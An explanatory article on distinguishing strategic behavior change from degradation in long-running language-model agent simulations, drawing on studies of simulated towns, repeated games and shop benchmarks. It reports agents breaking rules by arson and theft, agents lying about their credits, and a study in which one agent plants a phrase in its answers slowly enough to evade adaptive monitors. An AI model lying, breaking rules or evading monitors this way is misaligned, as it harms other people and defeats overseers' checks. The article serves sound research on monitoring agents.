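# How to tell whether an AI agent's behavior changed by strategy or by degradation

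## What is the difference between a strategic change and degradation?

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model reads a record of its situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Researchers place these agents in long simulations, from two-player games of several hundred rounds to small artificial towns, and the agents often change how they act partway through. For example, an agent that has been cooperating starts to defect, or one that runs a shop stops restocking. The change may be a reasoned response to events, or the agent may have lost track of what is going on.

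A simulated town from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a strategic change from degradation. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents, which ran for 15 days. The copies had the same rules, roles and starting conditions, and differed only in the underlying model. Four ran on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The agents could talk, vote on laws and earn the credits they needed to recharge their energy. They could also punch, steal and burn down buildings, though the rules forbade all three. The team ran each configuration several times and published figures from one representative run of each.

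In the mixed world, recorded crimes rose fast and then levelled off, which didn't happen in any of the single-model worlds. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint of its own. Their survival figures suggest a third possible cause, the deaths of agents, because only three of the ten were still alive at the end. Emergence AI, the company behind the platform, also points to the deaths in its announcement, *Emergence World*, which places the plateau at the point when seven agents died. The announcement counts 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, of which two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216. If either of them was among the dead, the curve would have flattened even if no surviving agent had changed its behavior.

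The crime curve is compatible with restraint, saturation, and death. Restraint would be a change of strategy, but death is not a change of behavior. Saturation is vaguer, and could describe either an agent with nothing left to gain from arson or one stuck repeating the same behavior.

### What the agent has to go on

A model's context is everything it receives when it chooses its next action. In a simple game, this fits on a page. The prompt in *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among agents, gives the number of rounds, the points for each pair of choices and the goal of maximizing the total score, followed by one line of the agent's past moves and one of its co-player's. These two lines are the history, the part of the context that records earlier actions, messages and results. The model has no other record of the game, so without them round 200 would look the same as round 1.

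Longer runs produce more text than the context can hold, so developers add memory stores, which are files or databases outside the model. Software copies selected material from them into the context. An agent in Emergence World has three stores: a timestamped log of events, a diary of periodic self-summaries, and a record of its relationships with the other agents. At the start of every turn, the software builds a new prompt from stored memories, compressed summaries of past experience and conversations, and current facts such as the agent's location and energy level.

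An agent on day 12 is therefore working partly from a summary of the earlier days, and that summary can be wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing loses some detail each time and gradually makes the stored memory less accurate. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, points out that a summary written months ago can also override fresh evidence simply because the retrieval software ranks it higher.

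### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on changing behavior uses social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard one is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses the usual points, with the agent's score first in each pair:

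| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Both players can reason this way, and if they do, each gets 1 point when both could have gotten 3 by cooperating.

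When the game is repeated, cooperation can earn more than defection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told their agents that after each round the game would very probably go on, for example with a probability of 99%. At that probability, ignoring any cap on the number of rounds, the game lasts 100 rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after, steady cooperation earns an expected 3 × 100 = 300 points. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the 99 further rounds expected, or 104 in all. Against this partner, cooperation earns more whenever the chance of another round is above one half. Against a partner that always cooperates, defection earns more in every round. A player who cares only about points may therefore have good reason to do either, and can rationally switch after learning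 something about the partner. Researchers usually summarize play as a cooperation rate, the share of moves in which an agent cooperates.

### Why the model itself is not what changed

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns a context into an action. In an ordinary simulation, they stay fixed throughout. The agent's action *a* in round *t* is a random draw from a distribution π_θ(a | c_t), where θ stands for the weights and c_t for the context in that round. So if an agent cooperates in round 300 and defects in round 301, either the context changed or the draw came out differently.

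The context can change because the history has grown, software has rewritten a memory store, or something happened in the environment. *Agent Drift* (2026) also argues that when behavior deteriorates over long interactions, the source must be the context and the sampling, since nobody retrains the agents. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that agents can quietly become less reliable after deployment while their weights are frozen, and groups the causes into four memory processes: compression, interference, revision and maintenance.

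A single defection may be due to chance alone. Most experiments sample the model's output with some randomness, so an agent may have a small probability of defecting in every round. If that probability is 1%, the agent has about a 95% chance of defecting at least once in 300 rounds.

When a model's weights are fixed, an experimenter can change a single input and see whether the old behavior comes back. Researchers can't do this with people, but a model's inputs are text and data, which anyone with access to the run can save, copy and edit. Most of the tests for telling strategy from degradation are versions of this experiment.

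The model behind an agent can sometimes change during an experiment. Some systems adjust their weights while they run, a technique known as test-time learning. A company may also replace the model behind its online service partway through without telling anyone. The experimenter has to rule out both possibilities first.

### Two kinds of change

A strategic change in behavior comes from a working link between the agent's goals, its view of the situation, and its actions. Degradation is a change that happens because that link has failed: the agent has lost facts it needs, holds false beliefs, repeats itself in a loop, or copies old text regardless of what is happening now. "Goal" and "belief" are functional terms here and don't imply an inner life. For example, an agent believes that its partner defected last round if its answers and moves are consistent with the partner having defected.

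Kade, an agent in the mixed town that ran on Claude, looks like a good example of a strategic change. It had committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora, citing the fires, and then stole credits from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. The target, timing and stated reason all fit the events. Akkil and colleagues prefer the term "normative drift", meaning that an agent takes on the norms of the population around it. They report no rerun of day 10 without the fires, which might have helped separate retaliation from imitation. I think retaliation is more likely because Kade targeted only Flora, but the evidence doesn't settle it.

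Both strategic change and degradation can produce good or bad behavior. An agent that learns its partner never retaliates, and starts to defect for 5 points a round, is behaving badly even though its reasoning is sound. A confused agent can look well behaved. If its partner's last ten defections have dropped out of its history, it keeps cooperating because it knows of no reason to stop. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes by Emergence AI's count, but its agents also neglected the actions that would have kept them alive, and all ten were dead within seven days, so the low crime count is not good evidence of restraint. Even the all-Claude town, which recorded no crimes, had agents that lied about how many credits they held.

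*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction similar to this one, but not identical. In the study, agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, choosing products, setting prices and managing cash to end the year with the highest net assets. Over 48 runs with eight models, the best configuration averaged 27.3% of what human participants who had never run such a shop achieved. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to two kinds of failure. An agent loses operational coherence when it intervenes less and less and stops following up on its own decisions. For example, with one of the study's two agent frameworks, Qwen3.7-Max went from acting in 68% of its decision windows to 23%. An agent loses strategic coherence when it stays busy but drifts away from the goal, or keeps to a policy after the evidence has turned against it.

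Both of these are failures, so the scheme has no category for a sound change of strategy. They can also overlap. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. Measured by activity, this was an operational collapse, but it began with a mistaken judgment, since the agent still had useful actions available. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the operational decline they saw to strategic drift.

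### Cases that fit neither cleanly

Learning is the most benign of these. Without any change to its weights, an agent can write down what worked and act differently the next day. If the lesson is sound, the change is strategic. But the note stays in the agent's memory after circumstances change, and Ding and colleagues warn that agents can reuse skills drawn from one success where they no longer fit. The learned behavior has then become degradation, though there is no single moment when it switched.

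An agent's behavior can change because its environment changes, even if its policy for responding stays the same. Kade may have been disposed to retaliate all along but had no occasion to in a town without arson. Such a change is closer to strategy than to degradation because the agent is still responding to events, but it would be misleading to say that the agent had revised its plans.

Habits copied from the history are harder to classify as strategy or degradation. Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text before them. Liu and colleagues propose that cooperation breaks down this way in many of their games: one stray defection provokes a retaliation, both stay in the context for many rounds, and the accumulating defections make the model more likely to defect again. The first retaliation may have been reasoned, while the fiftieth may be little more than the continuation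 of a pattern, but an agent still retaliating deliberately would make the same moves.

An agent can also follow a plan that would be sound if its beliefs were true. On day 282 of one MerchantBench run, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots in its shop. That would have been sensible three days before closing, but the shop had 83 days left, and the agent noticed its mistake only after day 285 had passed. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, which was untrue in this simulation. Its range gradually shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

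In both shops, the agent acted reasonably on a belief that the evidence did not support. Under the definition above, such a false belief counts as degradation when the agent has lost or garbled information it once had, as with the end date. The theory about customers is closer to an ordinary reasoning mistake, which a human shopkeeper with a perfect memory might also make. A useful diagnosis would identify what failed, because better record-keeping might fix the first error but would probably not help with the second.

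### Three hundred rounds, then a defection

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against the same partner for 500 rounds, with no announced end. It cooperates for the first 300 rounds, then defects in every remaining round.

An agent that starts defecting after round 300 may be punishing its partner for defecting in that round. Or the partner may have revealed that it is a simple program that always cooperates, and the agent is defecting to score more points. Or the software may have condensed the history after round 300 and swapped the names of the two options in the summary, so that the agent defects while trying to cooperate. The agent's moves are the same in all three cases, so the moves alone can't show which one happened.

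Someone measuring how cooperative the model is will record a cooperation rate of 60% in every case, but the figure means something different in each. If the agent was punishing its partner, the 60% describes this pairing, and the rate would have been higher with a more reliable partner. If it was exploiting a harmless program, the last 200 rounds are the most informative part of the run, because they show what the model does when cheating has no consequences. If the summary was garbled, those 200 rounds provide almost no evidence about the model's willingness to cooperate and should be excluded from the estimate.

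Liu and colleagues tested seven models in four social dilemmas and varied only how many past rounds the agents could see. Cooperation fell with a longer history in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of moves when it saw the last two rounds and in 20.6% when it saw the last 80. The weights and the payoffs were the same in both conditions. Two testers who each tried only one of these conditions would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model reliably cooperates.

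## How much can the record of actions show by itself?

The log of an agent's actions is the easiest evidence to collect. Every simulation produces one, and a researcher can analyze it without access to the model. Researchers can often tell from the log that an agent's behavior changed, and roughly when. The log is much weaker evidence of why it changed, and a longer log would only partly help.

### Behavior doesn't fix goals or competence

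Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer people's preferences from their behavior. People make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't determine both, however much of it the observer sees. They wrote about humans, but the core of the proof applies to any agent.

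The proof uses three objects. A policy π gives the agent's action in every state, and a state can include the whole history so far. A reward function R represents what the agent wants by scoring each action in each state between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and errors. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) = π, meaning an agent with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly like this one.

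With the right planner, any reward function at all will fit any policy. For example, the planner could be one that outputs π no matter what reward function it receives. Take the agent that cooperates for 300 rounds and then defects for 200. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three odd pairs that fit it perfectly:

- The agent wants nothing. Every action has a reward of zero, and the planner produces these 500 moves regardless.
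- The agent wants exactly what it does. Each move it makes earns 1, any other move earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants the opposite of what it does. Each move it makes earns −1, any other move earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The same 500 moves can count as flawless strategy or as total failure, depending on what the agent wanted. If it wanted to do exactly what it did, it made no mistakes, but if it wanted the opposite, it made one in every round.

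Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The odd pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, because a program that produces the policy needs just a few extra instructions to produce any of them. A realistic account has to specify which mistakes the agent makes, how large they are and when they occur, which makes its program longer. We can't even use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If the scores change sign and the planner seeks low scores instead of high ones, the behavior stays the same and the program is about as short.

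The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is the weaker part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported by evidence about human psychology. An agent in a two-choice game may be much simpler than a person, and a realistic account such as "copy the partner's last move in order to score points" is a short program. But the odd pairs are also short whenever the policy is short, so in a simple game the realistic account can at best be as simple as they are.

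According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observers need to bring normative assumptions to the data, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share such assumptions. A common assumption in machine learning is that an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with some random noise. This works badly when the agent's mistakes are systematic.

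An experimenter studying a language-model agent has an advantage over someone watching a stranger, because the experimenter wrote the goal into the prompt. If the prompt asks for the highest total score, the experimenter can reasonably start by assuming that the agent is trying to maximize its score. This assumption may be wrong, since training may have given the model a preference for fairness that the prompt doesn't override. But it can be challenged, and it excludes the possibility that the agent has no goal.

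Experiments alone can't replace such assumptions. The proof supposes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so no further test could reveal anything new. A real log covers only the states that one run passed through. It doesn't include, for instance, what the agent would have done in round 301 if the software had given it a different summary. An experiment can fill that gap and show which inputs the behavior depends on, but deciding whether that dependence is sensible still requires a judgment about goals.

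### Rational players have many options

Even if the experimenter assumes that both players want points and play well, a great variety of moves in a long repeated game would fit that assumption. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only its own. The folk theorem is roughly that, in a game likely to go on for a long time, players in equilibrium can sustain any combination of average scores the game allows, provided that each gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with the points given earlier, a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting.

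For example, two players might cooperate for 300 rounds. From round 301, the agent defects in every third round while its partner keeps cooperating. If either player departs from this schedule, both defect forever. If there is always a 99% chance of another round, a partner facing one of the agent's defections can expect about 199 points from then on if it keeps cooperating as scheduled, and 100 if it retaliates. The agent would also lose by departing from the schedule. Both players are acting rationally throughout, yet the agent's cooperation rate drops from 100% to 67% after round 300.

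The theorem still excludes some behavior. A player who wants only points won't cooperate forever with a partner that always defects, because it would average 0 points per round when it could get 1 by defecting. Two such players also can't agree to cooperate until a date they both know and defect from then on, because each would gain by defecting one round early, then one round before that, and so on back to the start. The same reasoning applies to a game with a known last round. So the moves can rule out some strategic explanations, given assumptions about the goal and the length of the game.

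A fit with some equilibrium is much weaker evidence, because there are so many equilibria that a confused agent's moves may match one by accident. The theorem also doesn't predict which equilibrium the players will choose.

### Finding the change point

Logs are more useful for establishing when behavior changed. A change point is the moment when the statistical pattern of an agent's actions shifts. One standard test for it is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The tester specifies how likely each observation would be before the change and how likely it would be afterwards. For each new observation, the test divides the second probability by the first and adds the natural logarithm of the result to a running total. The total tends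 to fall before the change and rise after it.

Suppose an agent normally cooperates in 90% of rounds, and the tester wants to know if the rate has dropped to 30%. The tester keeps a running total that starts at zero. A drop to 30% would raise the probability of a defection from 0.1 to 0.7, making it seven times as likely, so the tester adds ln 7, or about 1.95, for each defection. A cooperation would be one third as likely, so the tester subtracts ln 3, or about 1.10, for each cooperation. If the total would fall below zero, the tester sets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, here 5.

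| Round | Agent's move | Change in total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 | Cooperate | −1.10 | 0 |
| 298 | Defect | +1.95 | 1.95 |
| 299 | Cooperate | −1.10 | 0.85 |
| 300 | Cooperate | −1.10 | 0 |
| 301 | Defect | +1.95 | 1.95 |
| 302 | Defect | +1.95 | 3.89 |
| 303 | Cooperate | −1.10 | 2.79 |
| 304 | Defect | +1.95 | 4.74 |
| 305 | Defect | +1.95 | 6.69 |

The alarm comes in round 305. The total was last at zero after round 300, so the best estimate is that the change began in round 301. The isolated defection in round 298 didn't matter, because two cooperations cancelled it.

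The floor at zero keeps earlier cooperation from hiding later defection. Without it, the total would fall by about 0.79 a round at a cooperation rate of 90%, and would be near −240 after 300 rounds. The agent could then defect most of the time for more than 200 rounds before triggering an alarm.

### False alarms and delay

An agent whose cooperation rate never changes will still sometimes defect several times in a row, and in this example three consecutive defections are enough to set off the alarm when the score starts at zero. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory behind such thresholds. If the moves are independent, a threshold of ln γ makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ moves. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least 148 moves.

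That figure is only a lower bound, and for these rates the average is more than 700 moves. Even so, an agent that cooperated 90% of the time throughout a 500-round game would set off the alarm in nearly half of all runs. A researcher who checks dozens of logs at this threshold will get many false alarms.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Xie and colleagues approximate the delay as the threshold divided by the average amount that each observation adds after the change. For a drop from 90% to 30%, the average is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.3 × 1.10, or about 1.03 per move, so a threshold of 5 takes about five moves to reach. Doubling the threshold to 10 adds about five moves to the delay and raises the guaranteed average time between false alarms to more than 22,000 moves.

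Small changes are much harder to detect. If the cooperation rate falls from 90% to 80%, each move adds only about 0.044 on average, so reaching the same threshold of 5 takes about 113 moves. By then, the change might have been over for some time. Xie and colleagues show the same problem with a simulated series whose average shifts slightly at observation 500. With one threshold, their test detected the shift after 60 more observations, but with a threshold half as high, it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

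The tester also has to choose the two rates, ideally before looking at the log. Someone who notices a bad stretch and then tunes the test to it will find an apparent change in many steady runs.

### Moves that depend on each other

The guarantee of 148 moves assumes that the moves are independent. An agent's moves rarely are, because each one is added to the history that the model reads before the next. Suppose an agent defects in 10% of rounds overall, but has a 70% chance of defecting again after a defection. The chance that any three consecutive rounds are all defections is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049, compared with 0.001 if the moves were independent. This agent will set off the alarm far more often without having changed.

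In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) proposes treating a model's interactions as one long dependent process, and suggests that the relevant change may be in how the next observation depends on the past. A tester can adapt CUSUM to look for such a change by replacing the probability of each move with its probability given what came before it. Tartakovsky and colleagues report that Tze Leung Lai showed a closely related test remains nearly optimal with dependent data, as long as the average score per observation settles to a fixed value. Specifying those conditional probabilities is the hard part for a language-model agent.

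In a two-player game, the most important thing to condition on is usually the partner's last move. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. If the partner's cooperation rate falls from 90% to 30%, the tit-for-tat player's rate does too. CUSUM on the raw moves will signal a change in the agent, even though the agent has followed the same rule throughout.

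The table compares this player with an agent that also used to play tit-for-tat but now cooperates 30% of the time, whatever its partner does.

| | Partner's cooperation rate | Agent cooperates after partner cooperates | Agent cooperates after partner defects | Agent's overall cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Tit-for-tat player, after | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
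| Unresponsive agent, after | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The overall rates are identical, and only the two middle columns show which agent changed. The remedy is to test the rounds after the partner cooperates separately from the rounds after it defects, though this leaves fewer observations for each test. If the partner defects in 10% of 300 rounds, only about 30 moves show how the agent responds to defection.

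Splitting the log this way doesn't work for every strategy. An agent might cooperate until its partner first defects, then defect forever. Its rate of cooperation with a cooperative partner would drop from 100% to zero, so the split test would show a change even though the agent's rule had stayed the same. The tester could condition on the whole history, but no two rounds have the same history, so there would be nothing to compare.

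A group's rate of a behavior can also change because its membership changed. In *Emergence World*, for example, the crime curve flattened as agents died.

The unresponsive agent in the table has changed, but the log doesn't show why. It may have lost access to its partner's moves, or it may have decided that responding to them was pointless.

### When the baseline moves

Change-point tests compare behavior with a baseline, but the right baseline for an agent that learns keeps changing. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on a small group of simulated agents. A control chart tracks a measurement over time and gives an alarm when the measurement leaves a band around the baseline average.

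The researchers gave 50 questions to a group of five GPT-4o mini agents. The answers to 10 of the questions changed from time to time, and the rest stayed fixed. Each agent began with a different share of the answers and could learn the rest by asking the other agents. At each step, the researchers converted all the agents' answers into a single number for the state of the group and charted it.

The chart gave repeated alarms after step 300 when its baseline was fixed at steps 100 to 300, though the agents were only keeping up with new answers. Most of these false alarms disappeared when the baseline always covered the latest 200 steps.

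The moving baseline, however, could miss slow changes. From step 400, Helm and colleagues made one agent replace real answers with a planted phrase, eventually in 75% of its replies. The chart clearly caught the change when this rate rose over 10 steps, but when it rose over 800 steps, the baseline shifted along with the behavior and the chart mostly stayed within its limits. In the slow attack, the other agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level than after the sudden one. Helm and colleagues prove that for any adaptive chart of this kind, some sufficiently slow attack can evade it, up to a limit that depends on the system. They conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off between flagging learning and missing slow change.

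They studied deliberate sabotage, but gradual degradation would pose the same problem. A summary that loses a little accuracy each time it is rewritten could shift an agent's behavior slowly enough that the change becomes part of the agent's baseline.

An agent's performance can also degrade while its behavior stays steady. In another condition, Helm and colleagues gave the agents a memory that kept its first answer to each question and ignored later ones. The group's behavior soon settled and stayed almost constant, but its accuracy on questions whose answers changed fell to about 20%, no better than chance. A change-point test would have missed this decline because the agents kept behaving the same way after the correct answers changed.

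### What timing adds

Once a test has shown when behavior changed, a researcher can check what else happened around that time, such as a partner defecting or the context filling up. Backlund and Petersson (2025) made such a comparison in *Vending-Bench*. Their agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. They had to order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of history, but the agents could also save notes.

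On average, every model stopped making sales before its run was over. Backlund and Petersson compared the day this happened with the day the context reached its limit:

| Model | Days until sales stopped | Days until context was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
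| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context can't fully explain the failures. The results for two models support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context stopped growing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context was full.

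The correlation is low mainly because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, and it rises to about 0.81 without that model. But even a high correlation wouldn't show that full contexts cause failure. A model that writes more each day takes fewer simulated days to fill its context and to reach the limit of 2,000 messages, which alone could make the two columns move together. A diagnosis also depends on whether sales stopped soon after the context filled in the same run, and these figures can't show that because they are averages over five very different runs.

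The dates don't rule out memory limits as the cause of the breakdowns either, although Backlund and Petersson reject that explanation in their abstract. Once the context is full, every new message pushes out older text, so an agent could lose a supplier's address weeks after the context first filled, and fail then.

Their experiment with context size is better evidence that length matters, because they set the length themselves. GPT-4o mini did worse with a limit of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. However, they tested only one model, with five runs at each setting.

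Backlund and Petersson learned more from reading the transcripts. Most failures began when an agent received an expected delivery date and assumed on the morning of that day that the goods had arrived. When it tried to stock the machine, it got an error and pursued an imaginary problem instead of waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In the worst o3-mini run, the agent made a similar mistake but later began typing its commands as ordinary text, so none of them took effect for about 1,300 messages. A sales log would show zeros in both cases.

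### How later models do

These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones no longer decline in this way. Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson developed the original benchmark, now has *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led its leaderboard with an average final balance of about $15,500. Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of degradation. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models each averaged more than $9,000 over six runs.

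Other recent models still stop early. In a vending simulation in *AhaBench* (2026), GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed all five runs with high average profits. Hy3 Preview completed only one. In the other four, it stopped placing orders and the software ended the run. It still made an average profit of $1,555, so anyone looking only at final balances would have missed the change. Shi and colleagues also saw activity decline in several of their online shopkeepers.

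A change point can also mark a recovery. In AhaBench, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept trying to stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of its five runs it eventually found a way to stock the machine and recovered, while in the other two it went bankrupt. A test on daily sales would flag the recoveries as readily as a collapse.

### Does failure become more likely in longer runs?

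If degradation comes from accumulated context, it should be more common in long runs. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents fixing real software bugs. It examined 914 failures in which the agent had found and edited the right functions but still submitted an incorrect fix. In about 40% of these, the agent had reached the correct code and then overwritten its own progress or kept reworking the code without settling on a solution.

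Kim and colleagues divide these cases into two groups. In "confused thrashing", the agent edits the right file at least three times and none of the edits survives. In "near-correct corrupted" runs, the agent writes something close to the correct fix and later spoils it. They measured the relationship with run length using Spearman's rho, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1:

| | Rho with run length | Share of failures, shortest quarter of runs | Share of failures, longest quarter of runs |
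|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups together | 0.32 | 21.7% | 63.7% |
| Confused thrashing | 0.34 | 10.5% | 52.9% |
| Near-correct corrupted | 0.001 | about 10–11% | about 10–11% |

Thrashing became much more common in longer runs, while spoiling a nearly correct fix did not. This is good evidence that spoiling a fix isn't simply a result of long contexts. Thrashing may be a cause of long runs rather than a result, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that keeps rewriting the same file will have a longer run. Some of the correlation also comes from how thrashing is defined, since an agent can't make three failed edits in a run that ends after two.

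In five of the near-correct runs, the agent had at some point written exactly the reference fix supplied by human programmers. Kim and colleagues resubmitted those five versions, and all passed the full set of tests. The log is enough to show that the agent discarded a correct answer in these runs, because the task provides an independent standard of success, which takes the place of a normative assumption. A prisoner's dilemma has no such standard, because whether a move in round 301 is correct depends on the agent's goal and what it knows about its partner.

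Timing can rule out causes that came too late. If an agent began to defect in round 301, a faulty summary written in round 350 did not cause the change. Earlier events are harder to rule out, because a lost fact may not matter until the agent needs it. The estimated date of the change may also be off by several rounds, or by many more if the change was gradual. In the 500-round example, retaliation, exploitation and a garbled summary would all date from just after round 300, so even an exact date would not show which one explains the change.

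## Does the old behavior return after a reset or with a fresh agent?

The agent in the 500-round example cooperated for 300 rounds and then defected in every remaining round. If something in its history caused the change, removing that history might bring cooperation back. An experimenter can reset the agent by removing some or all of the history from its context while the run continues, or bring in a fresh agent, a new instance with no history of its own.

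The simplest version of this test, which removes the agent's history, is hard to interpret because a coherent agent and a confused one may both go back to cooperating. An agent that defects to punish its partner needs the history to know that the partner defected. Experimenters can partly reduce this ambiguity by running several versions of the test that each remove something different.

### Seven versions of the test

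Suppose the experimenter intervenes after round 310, when the agent has defected ten times in a row. Every version of the intervention keeps the same rules, stated goal and partner, and all but the last keep the same model weights.

- In a full reset, the software deletes the whole history from the context but leaves any memory stores alone.
- With a shortened history, the agent keeps only the last few rounds. The context is shorter, but recent events are still there.
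- In a reset with a neutral summary, a few sentences of fact replace the history. The experimenter writes them from the log and leaves out the agent's own reasoning and plans.
- A fresh agent with no history takes over with empty memory stores. If the old agent had no memory stores, this is the same as a full reset.
- A fresh agent can receive the whole history as its own, so that its context matches the old agent's exactly.
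- The experimenter can give a fresh agent the same history but label it as a predecessor's. Every fact is still there, but the agent no longer reads the earlier moves as its own.
- A different model can receive the whole history. This keeps the context fixed and changes the weights.

| Version | If the change was strategic | If the change was degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The agent plays as it would with no record | The same, if the fault was in the deleted text |
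| Shortened history | Defection continues if the reason for it is still visible | Cooperation returns if length was the problem, but not if the agent is copying its recent moves |
| Neutral summary | Defection continues | Cooperation returns |
| Fresh agent, no history | The agent plays as it would with no record | The same, even if the fault was in a memory store |
| Fresh agent, history as its own | Defection continues | Defection continues |
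| Fresh agent, history as a predecessor's | Defection usually continues | Defection falls if the agent was copying itself, but not if it misread the record |
| Different model, same history | Defection continues if the new model has similar goals | Depends on whether the new model makes the same mistake |

The neutral summary separates the two explanations best, because it keeps the evidence and removes most of what could confuse the agent. But it is hard to keep neutral, because a sentence about the partner's defection in round 300 draws attention to one event out of 310. It would be wise to try several wordings.

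Ordinary agent software often uses a different kind of summary. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a paper on how agents can manage their own context, gives a typical template. It replaces the history with the agent's own notes and includes an instruction to trust them and continue. That makes sense for finishing a task, but it would be a poor test here because if the notes had swapped the names of the two options, the error would remain after the reset.

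A reset can also change the agent's behavior by itself. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) warns that deleting an early plan can silently change what an agent does later if the plan was still influencing it. The experimenter should therefore run the same reset at round 250, when the agent was still cooperating. If the agent starts defecting after that reset too, the effect of the reset at round 310 is weak evidence about what happened in round 301.

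### Why an identical copy is not a control

A fresh instance of the same model, given the whole history, has the same weights and context as the old one, so it doesn't provide an independent second opinion. The old instance has no private memory that the new one lacks, and a garbled summary in the history is equally likely to mislead either instance. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) resumes agents from their recorded messages with a new random seed, and describes the result as the same run from the agent's side.

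Identical copies can still show how likely the original defection was. If only 2 of 100 copies defect in round 301, it was unlikely. If 97 do, something in the context made it likely, though the copies can't show whether this was a good reason or an error. The experimenter also has to check that the copies match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that restored copies matched one another in all 24 states tested but differed from the live run in at least nine.

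### How much of the past the agents could see

The main evidence on how visible history affects cooperation is the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier. They tested nine history lengths, from 0 to 80 rounds, with three random seeds for each combination of model, game and length. Copies of the same model played all the roles in a game.

One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2 to 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. In the trust game, two players each get 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. The payoffs are different if only one cooperates.

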